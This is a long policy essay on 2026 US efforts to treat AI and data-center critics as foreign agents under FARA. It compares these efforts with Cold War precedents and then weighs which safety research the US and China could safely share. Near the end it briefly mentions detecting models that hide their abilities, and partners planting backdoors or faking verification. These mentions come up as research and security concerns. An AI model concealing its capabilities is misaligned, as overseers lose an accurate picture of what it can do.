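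The results in court don't follow an obvious rule. Prosecutors cited Bondi's memo when they dropped the foreign-agent charges against Cuellar. They continued to prosecute Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors, for allegedly working for China, until a jury deadlocked in December 2025. They also pursued Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of secretly helping South Korea. In February 2026 a judge rejected her argument that criminal enforcement of FARA chills protected speech (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*), but the department then halted the prosecution (Law360, *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*). In May a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman who had lobbied for a Venezuelan businessman (FARA.us).

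In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the department also announced that it would finish revising its FARA regulations, a process that began in 2021. In *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026), Covington expects wider exemptions for companies and law firms, and clearer rules for labeling digital media. But in Venable's *Meredith McCoy Discusses FARA Enforcement and Nonprofit Implications with Politico* (2026), McCoy, a lawyer at the firm, says she wouldn't be surprised if nonprofits ended up with less leeway than before. Foreign companies could then find it easier to lobby on AI through exempt agents, while foreign-funded charities found it harder.

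### Three letters about data centers

In early June 2026, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centers. Their letter appears in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the chairman, was fairly careful in his own statement, saying that entities backed by the Chinese Communist Party "may be attempting" to influence decisions.

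Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further in a letter to Blanche on June 10. Cotton (2026) accepted that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but wrote that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly trying to manipulate policy and opinion. He complained that nobody in the network faced FARA charges and asked for "a full investigation". His main source was Lyman's first report, but he stated its claims more strongly, writing that "various investigations" had found Beijing to be the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. The phrase "ultimate paymaster" comes from an accusation by the Delhi police that no court had endorsed.

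Senator Cotton cited a public panel held by Senator Sanders among his reasons for asking prosecutors to investigate a network. The panel is a poor fit with FARA, because the law covers agents who act within the United States, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke from China. Sanders could be an agent only if he had invited them at the request of a foreign principal, and Cotton didn't allege that.

A third letter followed in July, in which Republican lawmakers asked Blanche to examine groups with alleged ties to China and Russia, according to *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers* (Mizell, 2026). Like the others, it concerned campaigns against data centers. None of the three letters identified a foreign-directed effort to spread warnings about losing control of AI.

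### The inquiries into Singham's network

Officials were already investigating Singham for other reasons. In February 2026 the State Department told Congress that CodePink and the People's Forum, a New York nonprofit in his network, had links to Chinese influence operations, according to The Washington Times (2026). Singham says he doesn't work at the party's direction.

The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, has pressed hardest. It asked the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental for records, then subpoenaed them in July because they had "repeatedly failed to comply", according to *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026). One of the accompanying letters cites a finding that Singham's charitable fund at Goldman Sachs gave the People's Forum more than $22 million between 2017 and 2022.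 In May, the committee said it was considering changing the law to stop groups from using tax exemption to hide foreign influence (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026).

Goldman Sachs answered that every payment went to a lawful nonprofit and that the fund made none after August 2023, according to ScheerPost (2026). BreakThrough News said its lawyers had replied at length to the committee and pointed out legal flaws in its demands, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In the Intercept, Stern (2026), of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, called the subpoena an attack on journalism and argued that the Constitution protects favorable coverage of America's adversaries.

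Stern is right about coverage, but Congress also has a legitimate interest in whether a tax-exempt group takes instructions from a foreign state. The committee could test that directly by demanding contracts and correspondence with officials in China. Demanding a newsroom's other internal messages could expose sources who have nothing to do with China.

A federal grand jury in New York is also investigating Singham, according to Fox News, though an investigation isn't evidence of guilt. Grand juries work largely in secret, and this one could obtain the emails and bank records that outside researchers lack.

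AI is a minor part of these investigations. Jason Smith, the committee's chairman, has talked mostly about protests, vandalism and attacks on police. If investigators show that Beijing directed Singham's groups on other subjects, it would be more plausible that Beijing directed them on data centers too, but investigators would still need to connect Beijing to the data center campaign.

### Trump's posts and the September notice

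President Trump made the accusation much broader. In his "SICK conspiracy" post of September 14, he also warned "Traitors" to beware. In another post, he wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world and people who think data centers are bad for their neighborhood were both revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause". A few days later, he said the government would look for "BAD" using the existing civil and criminal justice system. Klippenstein quotes all these posts.

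On September 16, the Justice Department published a notice about foreign agents, warning citizens and noncitizens that they could be criminally liable for activity, including public demonstrations, that furthered "the propaganda or other goals" of a foreign power. The podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) calls the notice "unusual".

Klippenstein concluded that the department was threatening opponents of AI. The People's Forum saw the same notice as a threat to people protesting the war on Iran or the blockade of Cuba, according to its statement in Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026). The department named no particular protest, so neither can be sure. The timing gives Klippenstein some support, but the People's Forum also had reason to feel targeted because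 it had just received a subpoena.

Read against the statute, the notice is less sweeping than either of them suggests. FARA covers political work "for or in the interests of" a foreign principal, which is close to furthering its goals. But the law applies only if the person is an agent, and the department kept that condition. Its notice says, in a passage reproduced in Wiley's alert, that the duties arise "when a person acts in the United States as an agent". The department also acknowledged the First Amendment. Someone who opposes data centers because of her electricity bill has no duty to notify anybody, even if Xi Jinping would welcome her success.

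But other words in that passage have little basis in FARA. The department says that disclosure helps stop foreign governments from using hidden agents to "illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". FARA punishes agents who fail to register or who lie about what they do, but it doesn't make influencing public debate illegal. A reader who doesn't know the statute could easily conclude that it does, especially two days after the president called critics of AI traitors.

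### Charges and rulings since the summer

No FARA prosecution for campaigning about AI had become public by early December 2026, but the Justice Department did bring other foreign-agent cases. Its *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges in November against a man accused of surveillance directed at a Silicon Valley technology and defense company. In December, its *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) reported that a grand jury had charged a Chinese citizen with acting as an unregistered agent and making false statements. The Russian case fits Bondi's narrow 2025 policy much better than it fits the fears of September.

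In a ruling more relevant to activists, a federal appeals court in August upheld the convictions of four people for conspiring to act as Russian agents, including Omali Yeshitela, the chairman of the African People's Socialist Party, according to The Militant's *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026). The Militant, a socialist newspaper, attributes the convictions to FARA, but the charges came under Section 951. The trial court had sentenced all four to probation and community service, after acquittals on the separate charge of acting as agents.

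The case shows that political organisers can be convicted of felonies without stealing secrets, but the government has to prove that they agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control. An earlier FARA prosecution failed for lack of such proof. In 1951 the government indicted W.E.B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them because prosecutors hadn't linked the center to the foreign organisation it supposedly served. By then Du Bois was 83 and had spent months defending himself.

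Critics also worry about surveillance. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that lobbyists want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, which would let AI companies and law enforcement share more information. Its unnamed sources predict that officials will use this mainly to watch AI's critics. But one of the groups asking for the classification, Americans for Responsible Innovation, itself campaigns for AI safeguards. It argues that AI needs the same protection as dams and hospitals because so many essential services now depend on it.

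### Disclosure and fear

Officials have a good argument for enforcing disclosure. It lets people discount a message once they know that a foreign government paid for it, without silencing the speaker. According to the Justice Department, FARA requires disclosure to help the government and the public evaluate agents' activities. This aim is more modest than "filtering" foreign influence, and many people who want to hear Chinese scientists could accept it.

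The weakness of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is that ordinary people can't easily tell whether it counts them as agents. A volunteer who once attended a conference paid for by a foreign charity may not know what "request" means in the law, and a lawyer is expensive, so she may decide not to take part in the debate. *The War on 'Foreign Influence'* (Petti 2024), a libertarian critique, would have the government prosecute bribery and espionage "but leave mere speech alone". Bondi's memo came close to that position, though it would leave some paid and secret propaganda to civil enforcement, which has historically been slow.

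The best American evidence on whether people are likely to be frightened comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against espionage and theft of research that ran from 2018 to 2022. In many of its cases against academics, prosecutors accused them of concealing ties to Chinese institutions from the agencies that funded their research. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

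Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the program was ending. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they reported that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

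These figures suggest that disclosure rules change other people's behavior too, but they need some caution. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey, and nobody had asked the same questions before 2018. Respondents were also worried about anti-Asian violence and had watched the government arrest their colleagues. Data center opponents, by contrast, have so far faced letters, subpoenas and a hostile president, and most of them have no ties to China that an investigator could misread.

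The survey's findings apply best to AI researchers who were born in China and work in America. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The count is four years old and uses a first degree as a stand-in for nationality. Even so, if such people became afraid to discuss safety tests with former classmates in Beijing, the United States would lose contacts that few other Americans could replace. Some might avoid safety policy, and American debates would then lose people whom Lyman's rule was never meant to exclude.

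Foreign-agent laws abroad have had harsher effects. Ethiopia passed a law in 2009 that barred groups from working on human rights and other political subjects if more than a tenth of their money came from foreign sources. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy et al., 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, along with many sham organisations that had existed mainly to collect grants. The survivors often changed their names or moved into safer work. FARA doesn't cut off anyone's foreign money, and American groups can usually raise funds at home, so the Ethiopian result is weak evidence of what registration alone would do. It is better evidence of what might happen if Congress made tax exemption depend on refusing foreign grants.

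### Narrower ways to require disclosure

Legislators have several alternatives to a general warning. Townspeople would learn more from Lyman's proposal on nonprofits' foreign funding than from FARA, because the proposal would cover grants that came without instructions. But it would treat a Swiss climate donor and a Chinese ministry alike. A report naming every large donor to a campaign, foreign or not, would remove the suspicion that officials care only about one side's backers, but donors would lose their privacy.

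Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed letting the Justice Department issue civil demands for documents under FARA, according to ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act*. Investigators could then look for instructions from a foreign principal without first preparing a criminal case. Judges would need the power to refuse demands based only on a group's opinions. Otherwise, the department could demand documents from any group that agrees with Beijing on an issue.

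Texas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and Oklahoma have also passed their own versions of FARA, which mostly cover agents of China, Russia and a few other rival countries, as Mayer Brown notes. These laws suit local disputes over data centers better than FARA does. But their definitions differ from each other and from FARA's, so a group that campaigns in several states would need separate legal advice in each.

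The department could reduce much of the fear without any new law. It could publish examples showing that a resident doesn't have to register just for sharing a China Daily article, nor a scientist just for attending a conference in Shanghai at her own university's expense, nor a group just for accepting an unrestricted foreign grant. It already answers such questions for people who can afford to ask. But in 2025 a law firm could find 17 of its opinions on its website only by keyword search, and they then became inaccessible again.

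## What happened when earlier debates faced the same choice?

In 2026 Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether a rival state was steering an American protest movement. The FBI had examined a similar question in the early 1980s, when it investigated Soviet influence on the campaign for a nuclear freeze, and it published much of what it found. Three other cases raised the question of exclusion in different ways: the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957; the Wolf Amendment, which has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011; and Britain's decision to invite China to its AI summit in 2023.

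### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, proposed to peace groups that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The groups already wanted the United States to stop alone. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if the demand applied to both countries. Nearly a million people attended a rally in New York on June 12, 1982, and that fall voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

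President Reagan was expanding the American nuclear arsenal and thought a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead. In his October *Remarks in Columbus to Members of Ohio Veterans Organizations* (Reagan, 1982), he said that "some who want the weakening of America" had inspired the freeze movement and were manipulating sincere people. At a press conference on November 11, he claimed that foreign agents had helped create the movement and keep it going.

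Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, cited government reports and magazine articles as evidence the next day. The Reagan Library's folder *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982* contains his list and a summary of the news coverage. Reporters found that the State Department's study of Soviet operations and an older House report did not mention the American freeze movement. In one of the articles, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* from Reader's Digest, Barron accepted that the movement consisted largely of "patriotic, sensible people" but argued that agents of communism had penetrated and distorted it.

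The administration also kept some foreigners out. The United Nations held a special session on disarmament that June, and hundreds of foreign activists wanted to come to New York for it. According to *Communists Flock to U.N. Conference* (1982), an article in the conservative weekly Human Events, the State Department identified them as members of Soviet-dominated organisations that were "seeking to exploit" the session. Officials refused entry to more than 200 Japanese campaigners against nuclear weapons, though the rally was enormous without them. The campaigners suspected that Washington didn't want the UN to hear what such weapons do to people.

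### What the FBI found

The Soviets called their influence work "active measures", which included forgeries, front organisations and secret agents as well as open propaganda. In March 1983 Representative Bill Young, a Florida Republican, released a declassified FBI report on how the Soviets had used such methods on the American peace movement. The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983).

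The Soviet Union did try to influence the debate. Moscow regularly gave the Communist Party USA money and instructions, and told it to make arms control a priority. In 1979 the party set up the US Peace Council as a branch of the World Peace Council, the largest Soviet front organisation. Two US Peace Council officials, both national leaders of the party, took part in meetings of the executive committee that planned the June 12 rally, and one ran the rally's logistics. They wanted the rally to criticize American weapons but not Soviet ones. After a quarrel, the committee announced that the rally addressed all nuclear governments but that "its primary focus is on the United States Government".

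The FBI could identify who provided the money, what the instructions were and who was in the meetings, which is far more than anyone has published about Chinese influence on AI safety. The people it identified got part of what they wanted. But the other organisers had their own reason for the compromise. They were trying to change American policy, and the Soviet Union already said it supported a nuclear freeze by both sides.

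The FBI concluded that the Soviets had not "achieved a dominant role" in the movement and did not directly control it. Most people at the rally belonged to independent groups and had "legitimate concerns about nuclear weapons". But the bureau cautioned that Moscow didn't think it needed control for a campaign to succeed, and that when a movement's aims match Soviet policy, nobody can determine objectively how much Soviet efforts contributed. The overlap in aims therefore can't prove either side's case about Soviet influence.

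The House Intelligence Committee had heard similar evidence in closed hearings in July 1982. Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, testified that officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had asked their contacts to help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. But he did not attribute the large turnout to communists. According to Time's *The KGB*, he said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement. When the committee published the testimony, its chairman, Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced that it contained "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement".

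The Wall Street Journal's editorial board thought Boland was rebutting a claim that nobody had made. In an editorial kept in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983), the board agreed that the movement would have existed without communists. It complained that communists had turned attention away from the Soviet arms buildup, and that sincere protesters were careless about whom they associated with. This is a much better argument than Reagan's, and the FBI's account of the planning committee supports it. But Reagan had claimed that foreign agents helped create the movement. By January his staff were describing this as a "careful and limited statement that there is influence".

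### What became of the freeze

In August 1982 the House rejected an immediate nuclear freeze and voted for one that would follow deep cuts to equal levels, which was close to Reagan's position, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The following May it passed a revised freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, The Press reported in *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan* (1983). The Senate defeated a similar resolution, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

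The accusations evidently didn't turn most Americans against the idea, since its average support in the polls barely changed between 1982 and 1983. The National Academies attributed the movement's rapid growth to domestic causes, such as the administration's early statements about fighting and surviving a nuclear war and its delay in opening arms talks. Reagan began telling audiences in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. In *Peace through strength…*, Peterson (2011) considers Wittner too generous. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably mattered more than the protests did.

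The freeze is only a partial parallel to the debate over AI. Reagan objected that stopping would leave the Soviets ahead, but in AI the Americans are ahead. A rival that wanted to use American protesters in 2026 would therefore have no reason to promote a mutual freeze like Forsberg's. It would promote a halt by Americans alone, which Forsberg had persuaded the peace groups not to demand.

### Pugwash and the Senate subcommittee

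Unlike the freeze campaigners, who wanted as much publicity as possible, the Pugwash scientists met in private. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for their first conference, which brought 22 people from ten countries to the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The participants came as individuals and could discuss nuclear weapons without committing their governments.

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, was suspicious of such scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in June 1960 it ordered the American chemist Linus Pauling to name those who had helped him circulate a petition against nuclear tests. More than 11,000 scientists from 49 countries had signed it. The subcommittee then turned to the conferences themselves and published a 139-page staff analysis, *Pugwash conferences* (1961).

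The Federation of American Scientists reprinted the staff report's 15 conclusions, several of which resemble objections a critic could raise to the Capitol panel. The staff concluded that the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which worked under party discipline, had chosen the Soviet delegates, and that Eaton openly sympathized with Soviet policies. They also concluded that the Soviet delegates had far more political experience than the Americans, who had "no clear understanding" of how the academy answered to the party. They saw the conferences as part of a Soviet plan to discredit American nuclear policy and weaken American scientists' will to resist.

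The staff were largely right about the delegates. When the conference met in Moscow in 1960, Soviet participants argued for complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as the party had told them to. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, a study of the early Soviet participants, says they had "overlapping loyalties" because they answered to the party but also cared about their standing with other scientists.

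But the subcommittee did not stop the meetings, and delegates who repeat their government's line can still bring arguments back to it. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London jointly proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to reveal secret underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy a deal that would allow a few such stations on Soviet soil. The two governments couldn't agree on inspections, so the test ban treaty they signed with Britain in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

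The argument over missile defense took longer. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that building defenses against missiles would only push the other side to build more missiles. Most Soviet officials found the idea absurd, since defending their own cities seemed obviously good. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when American leaders put it to him in 1967. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defenses.

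None of this proves that the scientists caused the treaties. American officials were making the same arguments directly, and the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a strong reason to negotiate. Much of the praise for Pugwash also comes from its supporters. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb*, for example, credits "back-channel" conversations with supporting the talks throughout the Cold War. Others' decision to rely on Pugwash is better evidence that it was useful. *RG XXI-B*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, records that Pugwash was for several years the natural channel for American and Soviet scientists to talk about arms control.

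The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a second study of Soviet attempts to influence the Pugwash meetings, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, in 1964. Its staff had already had years to look for harm, but in the 15 conclusions it published in 1961, the subcommittee didn't accuse any American of giving away a secret. It complained instead that the proceedings were too secret, because the American public couldn't read what Khrushchev had received. A different kind of harm is easier to document. Pugwash scientists had also worked on controlling germ weapons, and their contact helped produce a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly built up an enormous program to make the weapons.

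Pugwash is a good precedent for private technical meetings but a poor one for Sanders's panel. Ruth Adams, an early participant, said in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* that Pugwash members "always tried to work through the official government negotiators", which she contrasted with Forsberg's appeal to the public. The Soviet delegates were useful because officials in Moscow listened to them. Xue's government posts do make him less independent, as critics usually complain, but they also make him a better person to persuade. Persuading him, though, would take a long conversation with American researchers, and 75 minutes in front of congressional staff offered little chance of one.

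AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. In 1962 governments owned all the nuclear weapons, and their scientific advisers could discuss limits without knowing any company's trade secrets. Companies own the most capable AI systems, so American and Chinese experts may know less about what the other side is building.

### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, went much further than the subcommittee's criticism. In April 2011, as chair of the House panel that writes NASA's budget, he used a spending law to bar NASA and the White House science office from using federal money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. The law also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites. Congress has kept renewing the restriction, though later versions let NASA go ahead with a project if it first certifies to Congress that the project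 won't pass on technology or data that matter to national or economic security, and won't involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

Wolf had two reasons. He thought China would use cooperation to acquire American technology, and rocket technology also serves missiles. He also considered it immoral to work with a government that persecuted religious believers, and asked whether anyone would have run a joint program with Stalin. (NASA did fly a joint mission with the Soviet Union in 1975, though Stalin was long dead.)

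People soon disagreed about how far the ban went. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, continued to meet Chinese officials because Justice Department lawyers believed Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that his office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on one of these meetings. Officials who fear breaking a rule also tend to apply it too widely. In 2013 NASA officials turned away Chinese citizens, some of whom worked at American universities, from a conference on distant planets at one of its centers in California. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf wrote to NASA that his law covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese state, not individuals at such a conference. NASA reversed the decision.

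The law's effect on security is hard to judge, because a theft it prevented would leave no trace. But it didn't stop Chinese spying on NASA, since hackers can break in without a joint project. Seven months after the law passed, intruders using Chinese internet addresses gained full access to important systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to the agency's inspector general. In 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign whose victims included the same laboratory.

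Prosecutors also used the funding restriction against professors. They accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA, which funded some of his research. A judge acquitted him in 2021. Zhengdong Cheng, who taught at Texas A&M, pleaded guilty in a similar case the next year.

The amendment clearly did not hold back China's space program, which has done well without NASA. China landed a rover on the Moon in 2013 and another on the far side in 2019, put a rover on Mars in 2021, finished its own space station in 2022, and brought back the first samples from the Moon's far side in 2024. European instruments flew on some of these missions. In 1992 Chinese leaders approved a plan leading to a space station, so it is doubtful that exclusion drove China to build one, as critics of the amendment sometimes claim. China was also outside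 the International Space Station before Wolf acted. The evidence that the amendment spurred China on is therefore weak.

American scientists lost some access to lunar samples. China brought rocks back from the near side of the Moon in December 2020, but researchers who depended on NASA money couldn't simply apply to study them. NASA cleared them to apply through a certification to Congress in late 2023. In 2025 China approved loans of the samples to seven institutions in six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States.

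NASA has also used the exception to prevent accidents. In 2021 it exchanged orbital data with China so that their spacecraft around Mars wouldn't collide. Each side shared a little information that the other could largely have worked out. Some exchanges about AI accidents might be similar, such as a warning that a certain kind of test misses dangerous behavior. Others would be riskier, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer could teach someone to build a better weapon.

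Wolf's law concerns joint projects and doesn't stop Chinese scientists from telling Americans what they think about space policy, so it is a better guide to a ban on joint safety research than to a ban on giving advice. Such a rule can also expand. In September 2025 NASA extended its restrictions beyond official contact by barring Chinese citizens from its buildings and networks, even if they held valid American visas.

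### Britain invites China to Bletchley Park

The fourth case is about AI itself. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments, companies and researchers to a summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI, and he included China. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him shortly before it opened, asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as an instrument of state control and national security, and that nobody could expect it to keep to what it agreed. Britain should work with its allies instead. Her letter came less than two months after news broke that police had arrested a researcher in Parliament on suspicion of spying for China. (Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.)

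Sunak replied to such critics that a serious strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. But he limited China's participation. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions might be suitable only for like-minded countries. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day, November 1, and people from Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also attended. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI companies, without China, and they agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release.

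China, the United States and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and that this called for international cooperation. China's signature was notable because its binding rules dealt mostly with other problems. But the declaration committed its signatories to no specific action, so Truss's prediction that China would break its word is almost impossible to test.

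The most useful result was probably the international scientific report on AI risks that the governments at Bletchley supported and Yoshua Bengio went on to lead. Countries nominated experts to its advisory panel, and China chose Zeng Yi. More than two years before Sanders featured Zeng by video at the Capitol, Britain's Conservative government had set up a process in which he commented on drafts alongside American and European experts. Readers can check the report's claims against the research it cites, which is a better safeguard than excluding Zeng would have been.

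Cooperation on testing developed without China. The network of AI safety institutes that governments formed in 2024 did not include it. China attended that year's summit in Seoul but didn't sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. By then the summits had moved away from catastrophic risk, so China's signature in Paris is weaker evidence of concern about safety than its signature at Bletchley.

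Bletchley's subject was similar to that of the 2026 dispute, but it involved a different kind of decision. A head of government chose the guests, officials came to speak for their countries, and nobody was trying to win over British voters. Britain also has less to lose than the United States if a rival misleads it about slowing down, because few of the leading AI companies are British.

### Interference, secrets and agreements

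The freeze shows that foreign interference and sincere domestic concern can exist in the same movement. Soviet money paid some of the people who planned the June 12 rally, and nearly everyone who came was worried about nuclear war. Pugwash had the same mixture among its participants, and often within one person. So Americans who fear AI could be sincere even if a Chinese operation were proven, and their sincerity wouldn't rule one out. The freeze organizers could have answered the Wall Street Journal's complaint without excluding anyone, by disclosing who belonged to the Communist Party and arguing openly about whether the rally should also criticize Soviet missiles.

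The evidence on whether secrets leaked is less certain. None of the well-known complaints about Pugwash or Bletchley includes an example of a secret lost through contact, but successful spies don't reveal what they took, and both meetings were about policy and general science. The hacking of NASA suggests that a determined rival has better ways to steal than attending a conference. That is a reason to protect computers first, but not to hand over sensitive designs, and British officials were sensible to hold some of their discussions without China.

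Contact produced agreements slowly, if at all. The missile defense treaty came eight years after the argument in India, and governments had to negotiate it themselves. The Soviet germ weapons program shows why they also needed ways to check compliance. Exclusion also achieved little. Refusing visas in 1982 didn't shrink the freeze movement, and the Wolf Amendment didn't slow China's progress in space. But these are only four cases, and we can't know what would have happened if the opposite decision had been made in each. China might have advanced even faster with NASA's help, and the test ban might have come in 1963 even if no scientist had ever visited Pugwash.

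## What can the United States discuss with China, and what has come of it?

The dispute over Chinese participation in American AI debates conflates making US policy, exchanging scientific findings, and negotiating between governments. Congressional staff who listen to a panel are helping to make policy, while two researchers who compare ways to detect a model that hides its abilities are exchanging findings. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping negotiated when they met three times between May and November 2026.

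A person can consistently welcome one of these and oppose another, because the risks differ. A rival who joins a policy debate may persuade Americans to do something that serves the rival's interests more than their own. One who joins a research project may learn how to build a better weapon or a better model, and one who signs an agreement may break it.

Many critics of Bernie Sanders's panel object only to Chinese advice on US policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attacked the event in April, spent much of the year negotiating with Beijing about AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute also allow for talks between governments. Jack Butler of the Wall Street Journal is unusual in rejecting collaboration itself.

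The panel is hard to classify. Sanders defended it as a meeting of leading scientists, and Zeng Yi's argument about the limits of mathematical proof would have suited a university seminar, but the audience worked for Congress.

The three activities also depend on each other. Officials can't negotiate a limit on AI training unless scientists have worked out how to check it. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so senators must eventually judge what China is offering. Separating the activities helps in deciding which risk to worry about, but a government that tried to keep them completely apart would negotiate badly.

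### Which subjects are safest to share?

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Since 2017, Americans who publish on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

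Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research countries could share with their rivals without much danger. The 22 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio, work mainly at Western universities and research organisations. One of them, Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so he has some stake in the conclusion that cooperation can be safe.

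They considered four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. It might help the rival more than the United States. It might expose secrets outside AI, for example if researchers had to describe a country's computer networks to study how a model could attack them. And a hostile partner might use the project to do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

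| Area | What the partners would share | A main risk | How hard it is to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Inspectors learn about a data center's security, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Written good practice, such as safety frameworks or a definition of an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favor its own companies | Less challenging |
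| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or a shared computing cluster | A partner uses the cluster to develop something dangerous | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Methods for finding out what a model can do | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance help the rival improve its own models | More challenging |

Verification did well because it usually means confirming something that the owner has already disclosed. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft using certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Each government knew in advance how much the others would see. Similarly, an inspector might confirm how much computing power a company used for a training run without seeing the model. The partners could publish the verification software and pay outsiders to look for flaws, which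 would make a hidden backdoor easier to find.

Few such methods work yet. In 2025 the tools for proving that a complex AI system meets a specification were considered "severely underdeveloped", and methods for checking computing use were at an early stage. That is a reason to do the research, but a treaty signed now couldn't rely on these methods.

Protocols carry little risk because the partners mostly write down what they both already know. The danger is political, since states and companies can use international standards to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues give examples of this, some involving China, but regard such misuse by Chinese participants as the exception.

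The broad labels cover work that differs greatly in how much it gives away. Sharing tests for false or biased statements reveals very little, while sharing tests of whether a model can break into computers may reveal a lot. Even simple tricks can be useful to a rival. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A tester who shares a trick like that with a rival also gives the rival a way to improve its models.

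Bucknall and colleagues do not support these judgments with measurements, and they did not compare the benefits of working on each area. They also wrote before models could hack as well as GPT-6 Astra can, and the details of a hacking test are now more valuable to a rival.

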